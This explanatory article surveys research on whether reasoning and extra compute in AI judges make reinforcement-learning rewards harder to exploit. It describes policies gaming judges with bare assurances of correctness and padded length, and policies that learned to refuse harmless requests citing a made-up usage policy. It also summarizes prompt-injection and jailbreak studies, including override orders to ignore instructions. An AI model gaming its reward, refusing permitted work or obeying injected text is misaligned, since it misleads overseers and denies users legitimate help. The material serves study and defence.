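# Does extra reasoning and test-time compute in AI judges make rewards harder to exploit?

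## What is judge compute, and what does it mean to exploit a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and learns to write more answers like the ones that scored well. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the score its reward. For a sum or a piece of code, a short program can often supply the reward by checking the result. Such a program can't grade a letter of condolence, so for tasks like this developers use a second language model, the judge, to score the answer. They also use judges in mathematics, because a program can fail to recognize a correct answer written in a different form from the answer key, such as 90° instead of 0.5π.

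Judges make mistakes, and a policy that trains long enough on a judge's scores tends to find them. One possible remedy is to increase judge compute, the computation that goes into each verdict. The judge can reason at length before it scores, several of its verdicts can be combined, or another judge can check its verdict. More judge compute usually makes judges more accurate on ordinary answers, but it is disputed whether it also makes the reward harder to exploit. The training experiments of 2026 gave conflicting results.

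### How a policy learns from a judge

Many of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the prompt asks for a letter declining a wedding invitation. The policy writes four letters, and the judge, marking from 0 to 9, gives them 7, 5, 4 and 4. GRPO subtracts the average score, 5, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 1.2, which gives the letters "advantages" of +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. The update makes the wording of the first letter more likely and the wording of the last two less likely, and the process repeats with another prompt. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the policy wrote eight answers per prompt and trained for up to 1,200 steps.

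The first letter's 7 produces the same push whether the letter is the kindest of the four or just opens with a phrase that the judge overrates. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured how often such pushes go wrong when imperfect test suites grade a policy's programs. In 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so the whole positive push went to incorrect code.

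Another way to use a judge is online DPO (direct preference optimization), which *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses. The policy writes two answers, the judge picks the better one, and the update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the judge picks the best, with no training. All of these methods put the policy's output under optimization pressure, which grows with the number of training steps or with n. Researchers also measure this pressure by the KL divergence, a statistical distance between the trained policy's outputs and those of the model it started from.

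### Three kinds of judge

The oldest design is the scalar reward model, a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher number. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) list two weaknesses of this design. The number is opaque, and the model's ability to generate text goes unused.

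A generative judge keeps that ability and gives its verdict in words or digits. An answer-only judge reads the prompt and two candidate answers, then immediately writes "A" or "B". A thinking judge reads the same material but writes a chain of thought before its verdict, so the verdict depends on the chain of thought as well as on the answers. Either kind can also score a single answer. Liu and colleagues used as the reward the average of the marks from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge gave each mark. If the judge gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward would be 7.4.

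In practice, the two kinds of generative judge differ in more than the chain of thought. Raychev and colleagues trained their answer-only judges on correct verdicts and their thinking judges with reinforcement learning. They point out that they are therefore comparing two training recipes, which does not isolate the effect of thinking.

### Ways to spend more on a verdict

Longer reasoning is the simplest way to raise judge compute. Liu and colleagues built thinking judges from one 8-billion-parameter model at three levels of effort, with chains of thought that averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens (words or pieces of words).

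The second way is voting. The same judge gives several verdicts on the same answer, each with a fresh chain of thought, and the final verdict is their sum, average or majority. Raychev and colleagues tried majority votes over 5 and 16 verdicts on a fixed set of stories and found modest gains in accuracy. When they trained policies, they went back to a single verdict per ordering of the two answers because of the cost.

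A developer can also add a meta-judge, a model that scores or selects judgments instead of answers. For instance, it might reject a judgment whose reasoning misquotes the answer.

Judging takes substantial compute because every answer the policy writes in training needs a verdict. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight graphics processors each for the policy and another four for the thinking judge. When their judges compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, the number of verdicts grew with the square of the group size and training took roughly six times as long.

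Using a larger judge also takes more compute per verdict, but a larger model has learned more, whereas a longer chain of thought gives the same model more room to use what it has learned. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 more therefore needs about 16 trillion operations. A 14-billion-parameter judge that reads the same text and writes one token needs about 28 trillion, though it finishes sooner because models write more slowly than they read. An experiment that tests a small thinking judge against a large answer-only judge therefore compares two ways of using compute, and the thinking judge does not necessarily use more.

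### Reward hacking, overoptimization and the gold judge

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by giving better answers. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the judge's score still rises while true quality falls. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A judge can make errors without the policy exploiting them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found no sign that the policy's wrongly accepted programs became more common during training, even though they earned reward.

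To see overoptimization, a researcher needs some measure of true quality besides the judge's score. Human ratings are expensive to use for this because a single training run requires thousands of them at many points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which made the first careful measurements of the effect, instead used a large reward model, or gold judge, in place of human raters. The gold judge labels the examples on which smaller judges train. The policy then trains on a small judge's scores, and the gold judge grades the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold judge is generally much larger because the small judge should be unable to capture it fully, just as no model fully captures human preferences.

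The stand-in doesn't fully capture human preferences. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up doesn't model any gap between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to human raters. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on Reddit votes for short stories. It agrees with 79% of held-out votes, but those votes were on stories written by people, and nobody knows how well it ranks stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with another model.

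A gold judge can also reward the same tricks as the training judge. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as their gold judge. Some of their policies learned to refuse harmless requests, cite a made-up usage policy, and append a note praising the refusal, and the gold judge gave these outputs high scores. If the gold judge's score falls while the training judge's rises, something has almost certainly gone wrong. But if both rise, the answers may be better, or the policy may have found an error that the two judges share. Mathematics allows a firmer check because a program can compare final answers with a key. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) kept such a program hidden from the policy, and it agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 answers.

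### Accurate, robust, or hard to search

People call a judge "good" in three senses, and they come apart.

Static accuracy is how often the judge agrees with reference labels on a fixed set of answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for pairs: draw two answers from some distribution, and count how often the judge ranks them as the true reward does. The distribution is part of the definition. A benchmark draws its pairs from a stock of existing answers, whereas in training the judge sees only what the current policy writes, so a benchmark figure can mislead. (Razin and colleagues also prove that a judge with perfect accuracy can teach very slowly if its scores barely separate the answers that the policy is likely to give. A policy that fails to improve has not necessarily been hacking.)

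The second sense is resistance to planted attacks. A researcher writes bad answers designed to fool the judge and measures the share it accepts, which is its false-positive rate for that kind of answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried 13 kinds of bad answer, including gibberish, empty symbols and bare assurances that the answer is right, on 471 mathematics problems. A judge that does well on the first test can still do badly on this one. Lyu and colleagues measured a static accuracy of 0.979 for a judge that accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of the problems.

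The third property is resistance to search. A policy in training tries thousands of answers per hour, then keeps and varies those that earn high rewards. It may find an exploit that is missing from a finite, fixed list of planted attacks, and it may never produce the attacks that are on the list. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, one judge accepted many of the planted patterns, yet the policy trained on its verdicts never exploited them. Only resistance to search bears directly on whether a reward is safe to train on, but it takes the most resources to measure because the test is a training run.

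A judge can have high static accuracy and still be easy to exploit, as an invented example shows. A policy gives 1,000 answers to mathematics problems. Of these, 400 are right, 580 are wrong in ordinary ways, and 20 consist only of the sentence "I have checked this result and it is correct." The judge rejects 20 of the right answers, accepts 10 of the ordinary wrong ones, and accepts all 20 bare assurances. It makes 50 errors in total, so it is 95% accurate. Training then follows a crude rule that is similar to GRPO but simpler. In each round, the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

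| Round | Right answers | Bare assurances | Accepted by the judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2% | 41% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 59 | 49% | 51% | 98% | 47% |
| 148 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 1% |

In the first two rounds, the ordinary wrong answers disappear and the share of right answers more than doubles. But the judge accepts right answers 95% of the time and bare assurances every time, so bare assurances have a small advantage that compounds each round. The judge is the same in every row. Its accuracy collapses because training has moved the policy's answers into the 5% of cases that it gets wrong, even as the reward climbs to its maximum.

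Best-of-n sampling does less damage with the same judge because it selects only once. Of the 410 answers the judge accepts, 380 are right, so best-of-n can do no better than 93% accuracy, however many answers the policy writes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that, in general, wrongly accepted answers limit the accuracy best-of-n can reach, while wrongly rejected ones only slow the approach to that limit. A judge that rejected half of the right answers but never accepted a wrong one would look much worse on a benchmark, but it would not limit best-of-n in this way.

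The example also depends on the judge's errors having a pattern. If the same 50 errors had been random, the policy would have had nothing to learn from them. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. They cite a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks. The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6% with a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

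### Why deliberation might help, and why it might not

The argument for judges that reason is that they can check claims, and a false claim is harder to disguise than a weak style. Given the bare assurance, a judge that answers at once reacts to how the text looks, and confident text looks like correct text. If the judge works through the problem first, it will find that the answer contains no number. Huang and colleagues observed that a chain of thought helped judges in the same way with honest but awkward cases, where it takes several steps of algebra to see that two expressions are equal.

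However, an answer can influence the judge's chain of thought. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker a larger target than a direct verdict does, because an answer that opens by declaring itself correct can steer the judge's first sentences, and the verdict then follows from those. Extra reasoning may also fail to correct a judge's blind spots, since it comes from the same model as the quick verdict would have. If that model takes an invented usage policy for a real one, a thousand tokens of reasoning may only produce a better argument for the mistake. Voting and second judges have a similar limitation, because they cancel errors only where the verdicts err independently. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges, polled together, provide about as much information as two independent votes.

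The invented judge shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose extra compute halves its wrong rejections and removes all of its ordinary false acceptances, but doesn't change how it treats the bare assurance. Accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, and the assurance still takes over, though about half as fast. Suppose instead that the compute only lowers the acceptance of bare assurances from 100% to 90%. Accuracy rises by just 0.2 points, but the assurance disappears because right answers now earn more reward. To prevent exploitation, deliberation has to push the reward for every bad pattern within the policy's reach below the average reward for honest attempts. On hard problems that average is low. If the policy can solve a problem only one time in fifty, a trick that fools the judge one time in five still earns far more reward than trying to solve it.

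## Does more thinking make language models harder to attack in general?

Much of the hope that thinking makes AI judges harder to exploit comes from research on protecting language models from hostile text. This research mostly studies two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if the user had written it.

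A judge is in much the same position as a model facing prompt injection, because it has to assess an answer without letting the answer control its verdict. Results on injection therefore apply to judges better than results on jailbreaks do. But injection studies mostly test whether models obey planted commands, and an answer can mislead a judge without containing any.

### The o1 experiments

Making models bigger had done little to protect them from attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning would do better. They varied how much reasoning they requested from two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train the models to resist the attacks.

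In their main test, the model receives a mathematics problem together with a block of text that its instructions tell it to ignore. The attacker controls the block and wants the model to answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. The researchers varied the attacker's effort in a way that suited each attack:

- In many-shot attacks, the block contains many examples of the model giving the answer the attacker wants, and effort is the length of the block.
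- In automated red-teaming, another reasoning model writes an attack, reads a description of how the target responded and tries again, up to 25 times.
- In soft-token attacks, the researchers used their access to the model's internals to optimize the numerical vectors that stand for words. Effort is the number of vectors or of optimization steps. No ordinary user could do this, so it serves as a rough upper bound.

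Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort. But for a many-shot attack of any fixed length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in a web page that the model had to consult to answer a factual question.

Zaremba and colleagues also tried 35 published jailbreaks on each of 60 forbidden requests and scored the model only on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. This imitates an attacker who knows in advance which jailbreaks will work best. The model's score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. Forty human testers, who did not know which reasoning level they faced, needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest of five levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels each took about 16 attempts, and 20 successful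 prompts per level are too few to rank them. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer times seven, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then succeeded less often as reasoning increased further. The researchers think a model needs some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction at all.

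### Where longer reasoning did not help

The clearest exception was requests for harmful information, where the automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity in the rules than to weak reasoning. The attacker would strip the harmful intent out of a request, and the target would answer the innocent-looking version. The grader counted this as a success, although the answer may not have broken any rule that the target had learned.

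They list four things a model needs to behave safely under attack. It has to tell instructions from data, a specification of the right behavior has to exist, the model has to know that specification, and it has to apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that reasoning helps with the last one. They compare the model to a judge in court, who can interpret a clear law more reliably with more time but can't repair a law full of loopholes.

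The comparison fits judges in training well. A judge has a clear rule to apply when it checks a final answer against a key, but not when it grades letters of condolence for warmth. A policy can learn to write letters that satisfy the wording of the rubric but would comfort nobody, and the judge will still be applying the same rubric however long it reasons.

In nearly all the mathematics tasks, longer reasoning helped against soft-token attacks, which feed the model optimized vectors in place of ordinary tokens. But with enough unrestricted vectors, the attack succeeded almost every time. The model was most vulnerable when its own task was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. Judges often face this combination, because checking a long proof is hard but outputting a high score is easy.

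An attacker can also interfere with the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which made it easier to fool. The prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. They also found that, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in cases of median length. The extra reasoning seems to go in unproductive loops. So requesting more reasoning helps on average, but an unusually long chain of thought on a particular input can be a sign of trouble. A policy could in principle learn to write answers that make its judge reason too little or too long, and a developer could watch for both by tracking the length of the judge's reasoning.

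### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning with budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they cut it off and asked for the final answer, and if it tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

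More reasoning again helped against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% with the largest. Its success at protecting secrets in its prompt also rose, from about 60% to about 80%. As in the o1 experiments, the budget made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

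Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to their prompts, which included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice and apply that rule. A developer can put the same rule in a judge's prompt, but it would not cover a bare assurance that an answer is correct, because such an assurance contains no instruction.

The results reversed when the researchers scored the chains of thought instead of the final answers. With 100 tokens of reasoning, about 90% of the chains from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 were free of the content requested in the injection, but with 16,000 tokens, fewer than 20% were. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law and explain it with a bound. If each token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the probability that a chain of L tokens contains a harmful one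 is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is one in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

The measure partly guarantees this result. Extending a chain keeps everything already in it, so the chance that it contains something harmful can only grow with length. A chain can also count as a failure even if the model later rejects the injected instruction. Wu and colleagues say the reversal matters less for prompt injection, where the attacker usually cares only about the final output. It matters more where the attacker wants dangerous instructions or a secret and can read them in the chain.

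During training, the policy normally doesn't see the judge's reasoning, because only the score enters the update. If the judge's chain of thought repeats the answer's false claims and then rejects them, the policy gains nothing. The condition for the inverse scaling law therefore does not hold, and the relevant results are those for final outputs, which improved or stayed flat. The policy can still learn something about the judge from scores alone, but it can do so with answer-only judges too.

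The condition would hold if a developer showed the judge's written critique to the policy, for instance to help it revise its answer. Judges that use tools are another exception. When Wu and colleagues let models make simulated calls to outside software while reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a budget of 8,000. A judge that runs the policy's code while reasoning could do harm before it reaches a verdict.

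Hidden reasoning can also leak. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. But those participants had an advantage over a policy that receives only a numerical score from the judge, because they could read the models' replies.

### Inputs unlike the training data

In the o1 experiments, extra reasoning protected much less against image attacks than against text attacks. A version of o1 with vision classified photographs that other researchers had subtly altered to fool a different company's chatbot. More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation called the robustness from inference compute hypothesis, or RICH. Under this hypothesis, extra compute protects a model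 more when the components of the attacked input are closer to the data the model trained on.

The idea is that reasoning defends a model by helping it apply a rule to the input, which fails if the model misreads the input. In an example from McDonald and colleagues, a vision model with no special training described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, as a person swimming. When they passed this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it chose the wrong category whether it reasoned briefly or at length. When they instead used a description from a model trained heavily on attacked images, Claude chose the wrong bird after brief reasoning but the right one after long reasoning.

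To test the hypothesis, the researchers compared three versions of the vision model LLaVA: one with no training on attacked images, one with a little, and one with a lot. The prompt contained a rule that contradicted what the attacker wanted the model to say. The researchers repeated this rule up to five times as a crude way of spending more compute. They then counted how many optimization steps an attacker with full access to the model needed to succeed.

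| Training on attacked images | Steps with no rule | Steps with the rule five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| A little | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| A lot | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Limiting the attacker to pixel changes a quarter as large kept the images closer to ordinary ones, and the lightly trained version went from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This supports the claim that distance from the training data matters, although repeating a rule is different from reasoning about it.

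Tests with actual chains of thought were less clear-cut. On 200 altered photographs, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 11 points for the heavily trained version, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 6.5 for the untrained one. Only the first two gains met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, which doesn't show that the gains differ from each other. Better evidence comes from a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, which gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning until the researchers retrained its vision component on attacked images. Some of the retrained versions still gained little, and McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible improvement in them.

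If the hypothesis holds for judges, thinking will help most with answers like those in the judge's training data. Optimization pressure moves the policy away from such answers, so thinking would help less as training continues, which is when it is most needed. Training the judge on the strange answers that policies produce would make longer reasoning more helpful.

This may not carry over fully to judges that read text, because McDonald and colleagues tested only vision models. Altered pixels corrupt what a model perceives, whereas a judge usually reads the policy's text intact. A gibberish answer is clearly unlike ordinary training data, but the sentence "I have checked this result and it is correct" uses familiar words, and a judge can understand it perfectly and still believe it when it is false. The hypothesis doesn't include a measure of distance for text, so we can't use it to determine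 which of these answers is further from what the judge has seen.

### Conflicting results since late 2025

Later tests have both supported and contradicted the o1 results. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) used long conversations to attack ten models and succeeded on 83.9% of 1,000 harmful behaviors. Model size had no detectable relationship with resistance, but the same model resisted substantially better with extended reasoning than without it.

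*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found the opposite when Alibaba's Qwen-Flash worked as an agent with tools. Turning on thinking made prompt injections succeed more often in nearly all settings. In banking tasks, the success rate of one kind of injection rose from 33% to 66%. The researchers suggest that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated injected goals but not at spotting them. This resembles the initial rise that Zaremba and colleagues saw. The effect should matter less for judges, because the injected goal is to award a high score, which takes no skill.

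Fortune (2025) reported on a jailbreak study in which attackers filled the model's reasoning with harmless content before the harmful request. The attacks succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning, 51% with reasoning of natural length and at least 80% with extended reasoning. The attackers influenced what the model reasoned about, so a developer who requests more reasoning can't assume that all of it will go into scrutiny.

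Anthropic has compared its Claude models with thinking on and off in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The table below shows the share of injection attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards. The first two rows come from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, which also covers the older Opus 4.8. The rest come from the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, in which Anthropic corrected earlier figures because some runs labeled "without thinking" had used thinking.

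| Model and task | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Sonnet 5, operating a computer | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.5% | 40.3% |

Thinking helped in four of the six comparisons and hurt in two. The Opus 5 coding result is hard to interpret because safety filters can redirect requests to Opus 4.8. In the same coding scenarios with a weaker attacker, the filters redirected 57% of Opus 5's requests and none of Sonnet 5's. But filters can't explain every reversal. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that on one outside benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the model used thinking and 14.8% when it didn't. In earlier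 Claude models, thinking had lowered attackers' success rate. Anthropic could not investigate the cause because it had no access to the test scenarios or the model's outputs.

One reason for the mixed record may be that thinking delays the model's decision. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) ran agents repeatedly from the point where they had just read an injection and measured how much of the variation in outcomes was already fixed by then. In one comparison, turning on thinking reduced that share by 0.24 (uncertainty range 0.09 to 0.46), though the size of the effect varied by attack. Agents had discussed the injection early in their reasoning in most of the runs where they obeyed it and in nearly half of those where they resisted, so noticing an attack was evidently not enough to defeat it. If judges behave the same way, a thinking judge may reject a deceptive answer in one sample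 and accept it in the next.

Reasoning also does little about some faults a model acquired in training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers planted faults in reasoning models through their training data. A habit of inserting advertisements persisted in about 80% of cases regardless of the thinking budget. A planted conceptual error became 12% less successful as the budget grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but it returned at 4,096 tokens and above. Similarly, if a judge learned in training to overrate a certain phrase, more thinking could reduce the error at first and then bring it back.

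### An attacker with a budget and a policy in training

The success rate of an attack depends on how much computation the attacker can use. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures the computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% chance of success. In one comparison, two versions of a model had similar success rates, but one took about 11 trillion more operations to break. That difference is real, but a policy with 8 billion parameters uses more operations than that to write a single 1,000-token answer.

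Repeated attempts can remove most of the benefit of thinking. In the September card, thinking cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40.3% to 19.5% of attempts. But when the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it succeeded at least once in 36 of them with thinking on and in all 40 with thinking off.

A policy in training makes far more attempts than the automated attacker in the o1 experiments, which was limited to 25. With eight answers per prompt and 1,200 steps, as in Liu and colleagues' longest runs, and an illustrative 64 prompts per step, a training run would produce 614,400 answers. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains a trick that fools the judge. An attacker with 25 attempts would almost never find it. In the training run, the trick would fool the judge about six times, or about three times if longer reasoning made the judge fall for it half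 as often. Each time, the update would make the trick more likely to appear again.

In other ways a policy is the weaker attacker. It starts out writing ordinary answers and has no plan to deceive. The automated attacker in the o1 experiments was given descriptions of how its target had responded, while a policy gets only a score. Honest improvements also raise that score, so training can reinforce them instead of tricks.

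But a policy can learn from an attack that only partly succeeds. Most attack studies record only whether the attack worked, whereas many judges give graded scores, and GRPO responds to small differences between them. Suppose a judge gives three honest answers 7.0 and a fourth, which contains a trick, 7.2. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the fourth answer has an advantage of +1.7 and the others have −0.6. The advantages would be the same if the trick had earned 9.0. So if longer reasoning cuts the trick's bonus from 2 points to 0.2, it makes no difference in a group where the honest answers tie. It helps when the honest answers' scores vary widely, because the smaller bonus then has little effect on the advantages.

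## Do judges that reason resist bias and planted attacks better?

Before training a policy against a judge, researchers usually test the judge on a fixed set of answers. A bias test changes something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and counts how often the verdict changes. An attack test takes a bad answer, adds text meant to raise its score, and counts how often the score rises. Thinking judges usually do better than answer-only judges on bias tests, but their results on attack tests are much less favorable.

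A judge's bias matters more in training when the policy can exploit it. If a developer shuffles the order of the answers, a judge that favors the first one only adds noise to the reward. But the policy controls the length of its answers and what it claims in them, so it can exploit a judge that overrates long or confident answers.

### The same model with and without thinking

The clearest evidence that thinking helps comes from small models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with thinking on and off. The models chose the better answer in each pair from RewardBench, a benchmark covering ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. They used the same prompt in both modes and judged every pair in both orders.

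Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy from 79% to 90%, and the smaller judges also gained about 10 points. The largest judge barely improved on ordinary chat, where it was already right 95% of the time, but gained about 19 points on both hard chat and reasoning. Even with thinking, the smallest judge did worse than chance on hard chat and safety, scoring below 50% on both.

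For the largest judge, thinking took 1.8 times as many operations as answering directly. The ratio is low partly because it includes reading the prompt and both answers, which takes the same work in either mode. Adding seven worked examples to the answer-only judge's prompt took 8.2 times as many operations and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. But on safety, a judge with a written rubric and no thinking reached 95%, compared with 88% for one that used thinking without a rubric. This fits the evidence from jailbreaks that reasoning can't make up for an unclear rule.

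Jayarao and colleagues then ran bias tests on the largest judge, using 1,000 samples. The table shows its consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after each change.

| Change | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming an author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
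| Assigning the author to a demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence, e.g. about volunteer work | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Making the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking raised average consistency from about 85% to 91%, but much of this gain seems to have little to do with resisting particular biases. The irrelevant sentence gives no reason to prefer either answer, so it roughly measures how easily any change to the text can tip the verdict. Without thinking, the claim about 90% of people changed 2.6 percentage points more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence did. With thinking, the gap was 2.0 points, so thinking did little to reduce the claim's extra influence.

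Even with thinking, consistency for verbosity, the last row, stayed well below the other figures. This is partly because the researchers tested verbosity only on hard chat and reasoning, where verdicts were less stable in general. On those two categories, thinking raised consistency under a change of order from 74.6% to 88.2%. So length was about as disruptive as order without thinking, but thinking reduced the effect of length less.

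Unlike the other five changes, lengthening alters the answer itself. It gives the judge more to check and can make a bad answer look thorough. On hard chat, the thinking judge still changed its verdict in 28% of cases. This is a concern for training because a policy can easily learn to write longer answers.

### Larger models and social pressure

Results for larger models are more mixed. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning relatives. It tested DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from R1 against the ordinary Llama 3.3. In one test, the researchers falsely told the judge that most people preferred the worse of two answers.

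On one set of human preferences, this claim cut R1's accuracy from 73% to 37%. Wang and colleagues concluded that reasoning doesn't protect judges from pressure to conform. But across four sets of preferences, R1 lost an average of 20.5 points, while its non-reasoning relative V3 lost 32.5. The reasoning Llama lost 27.8 and the ordinary one 36.5. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, lost only about 7. Reasoning seems to have helped within each pair, but other differences between models mattered more.

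When the researchers instead attached an authoritative-sounding endorsement to wrong answers on factual questions, the reasoning model lost fewer points than the ordinary one in one pair and more in the other. R1 lost 11 points on average and V3 lost 22, while the reasoning Llama lost 20 and the ordinary Llama lost 14. A model that learns to reason by imitating another model's output may not become as good at checking claims as the model it imitates, though these comparisons can't separate the effect of reasoning from the rest of the training.

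R1's chains of thought show one way that social pressure can sway a reasoning judge. R1 typically made its own assessment, identified a conflict with the majority view, and then revised its criteria until it agreed with the majority. Wang and colleagues also found a bias related to reasoning itself. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options made reasoning models more likely to choose the second. A policy could easily learn to write such phrases.

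A developer can't rely on a judge's explanations to reveal these biases. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favored answers labeled as written in 2025 over those labeled as written in 1950, and swapping the labels shifted their preferences. Yet the judges explained their choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness.

### Planted attacks

Results from attack tests are less encouraging. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a testing system called RobustJudge, described in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. They had a weak model write deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation, summarization, programming and mathematics, and checked by hand that the answers were bad. The attacker could change the answer but not the judge's instructions. Some attacks inserted fixed text, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, while others searched automatically for wording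 that raised the score.

Li and colleagues compared ten judges under seven of these attacks and found no consistent advantage for reasoning models. The attacks succeeded 92.1% of the time on average against gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge, compared with 82.8% against GPT-5 and 71.3% against GPT-4o. JudgeLM-13B, a much smaller model trained specifically to judge, had the lowest average success rate, at 62.3%. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was not consistently more robust than the non-reasoning judges.

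These success rates count any increase in score that a real improvement in the answer can't explain, whatever its size. GPT-5's scores rose often, but only by the equivalent of about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The average increase for gpt-oss-120b was 2.6 points, and it reached 8.6 when the attack told the judge to ignore its context. Even a small increase can matter under GRPO, but a larger one will outweigh real differences in quality more often.

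The comparison also can't show how thinking affected any one judge, because the models differ in size, developer and training, and Li and colleagues didn't compare a model with its own non-thinking mode. Thinking may have helped gpt-oss-120b somewhat, but the results show that a reasoning model isn't necessarily a robust judge.

### The effect of the judge's prompt

Another part of the study comes closer to testing extra reasoning within one model. Li and colleagues gave four small judges different prompt templates for choosing between a good translation and a poor one. A basic template, Vanilla, asked only for a choice. A more elaborate one, Arena-Hard, told the judge to write its own answer first, apply a list of criteria and explain its verdict, which required generating much more text.

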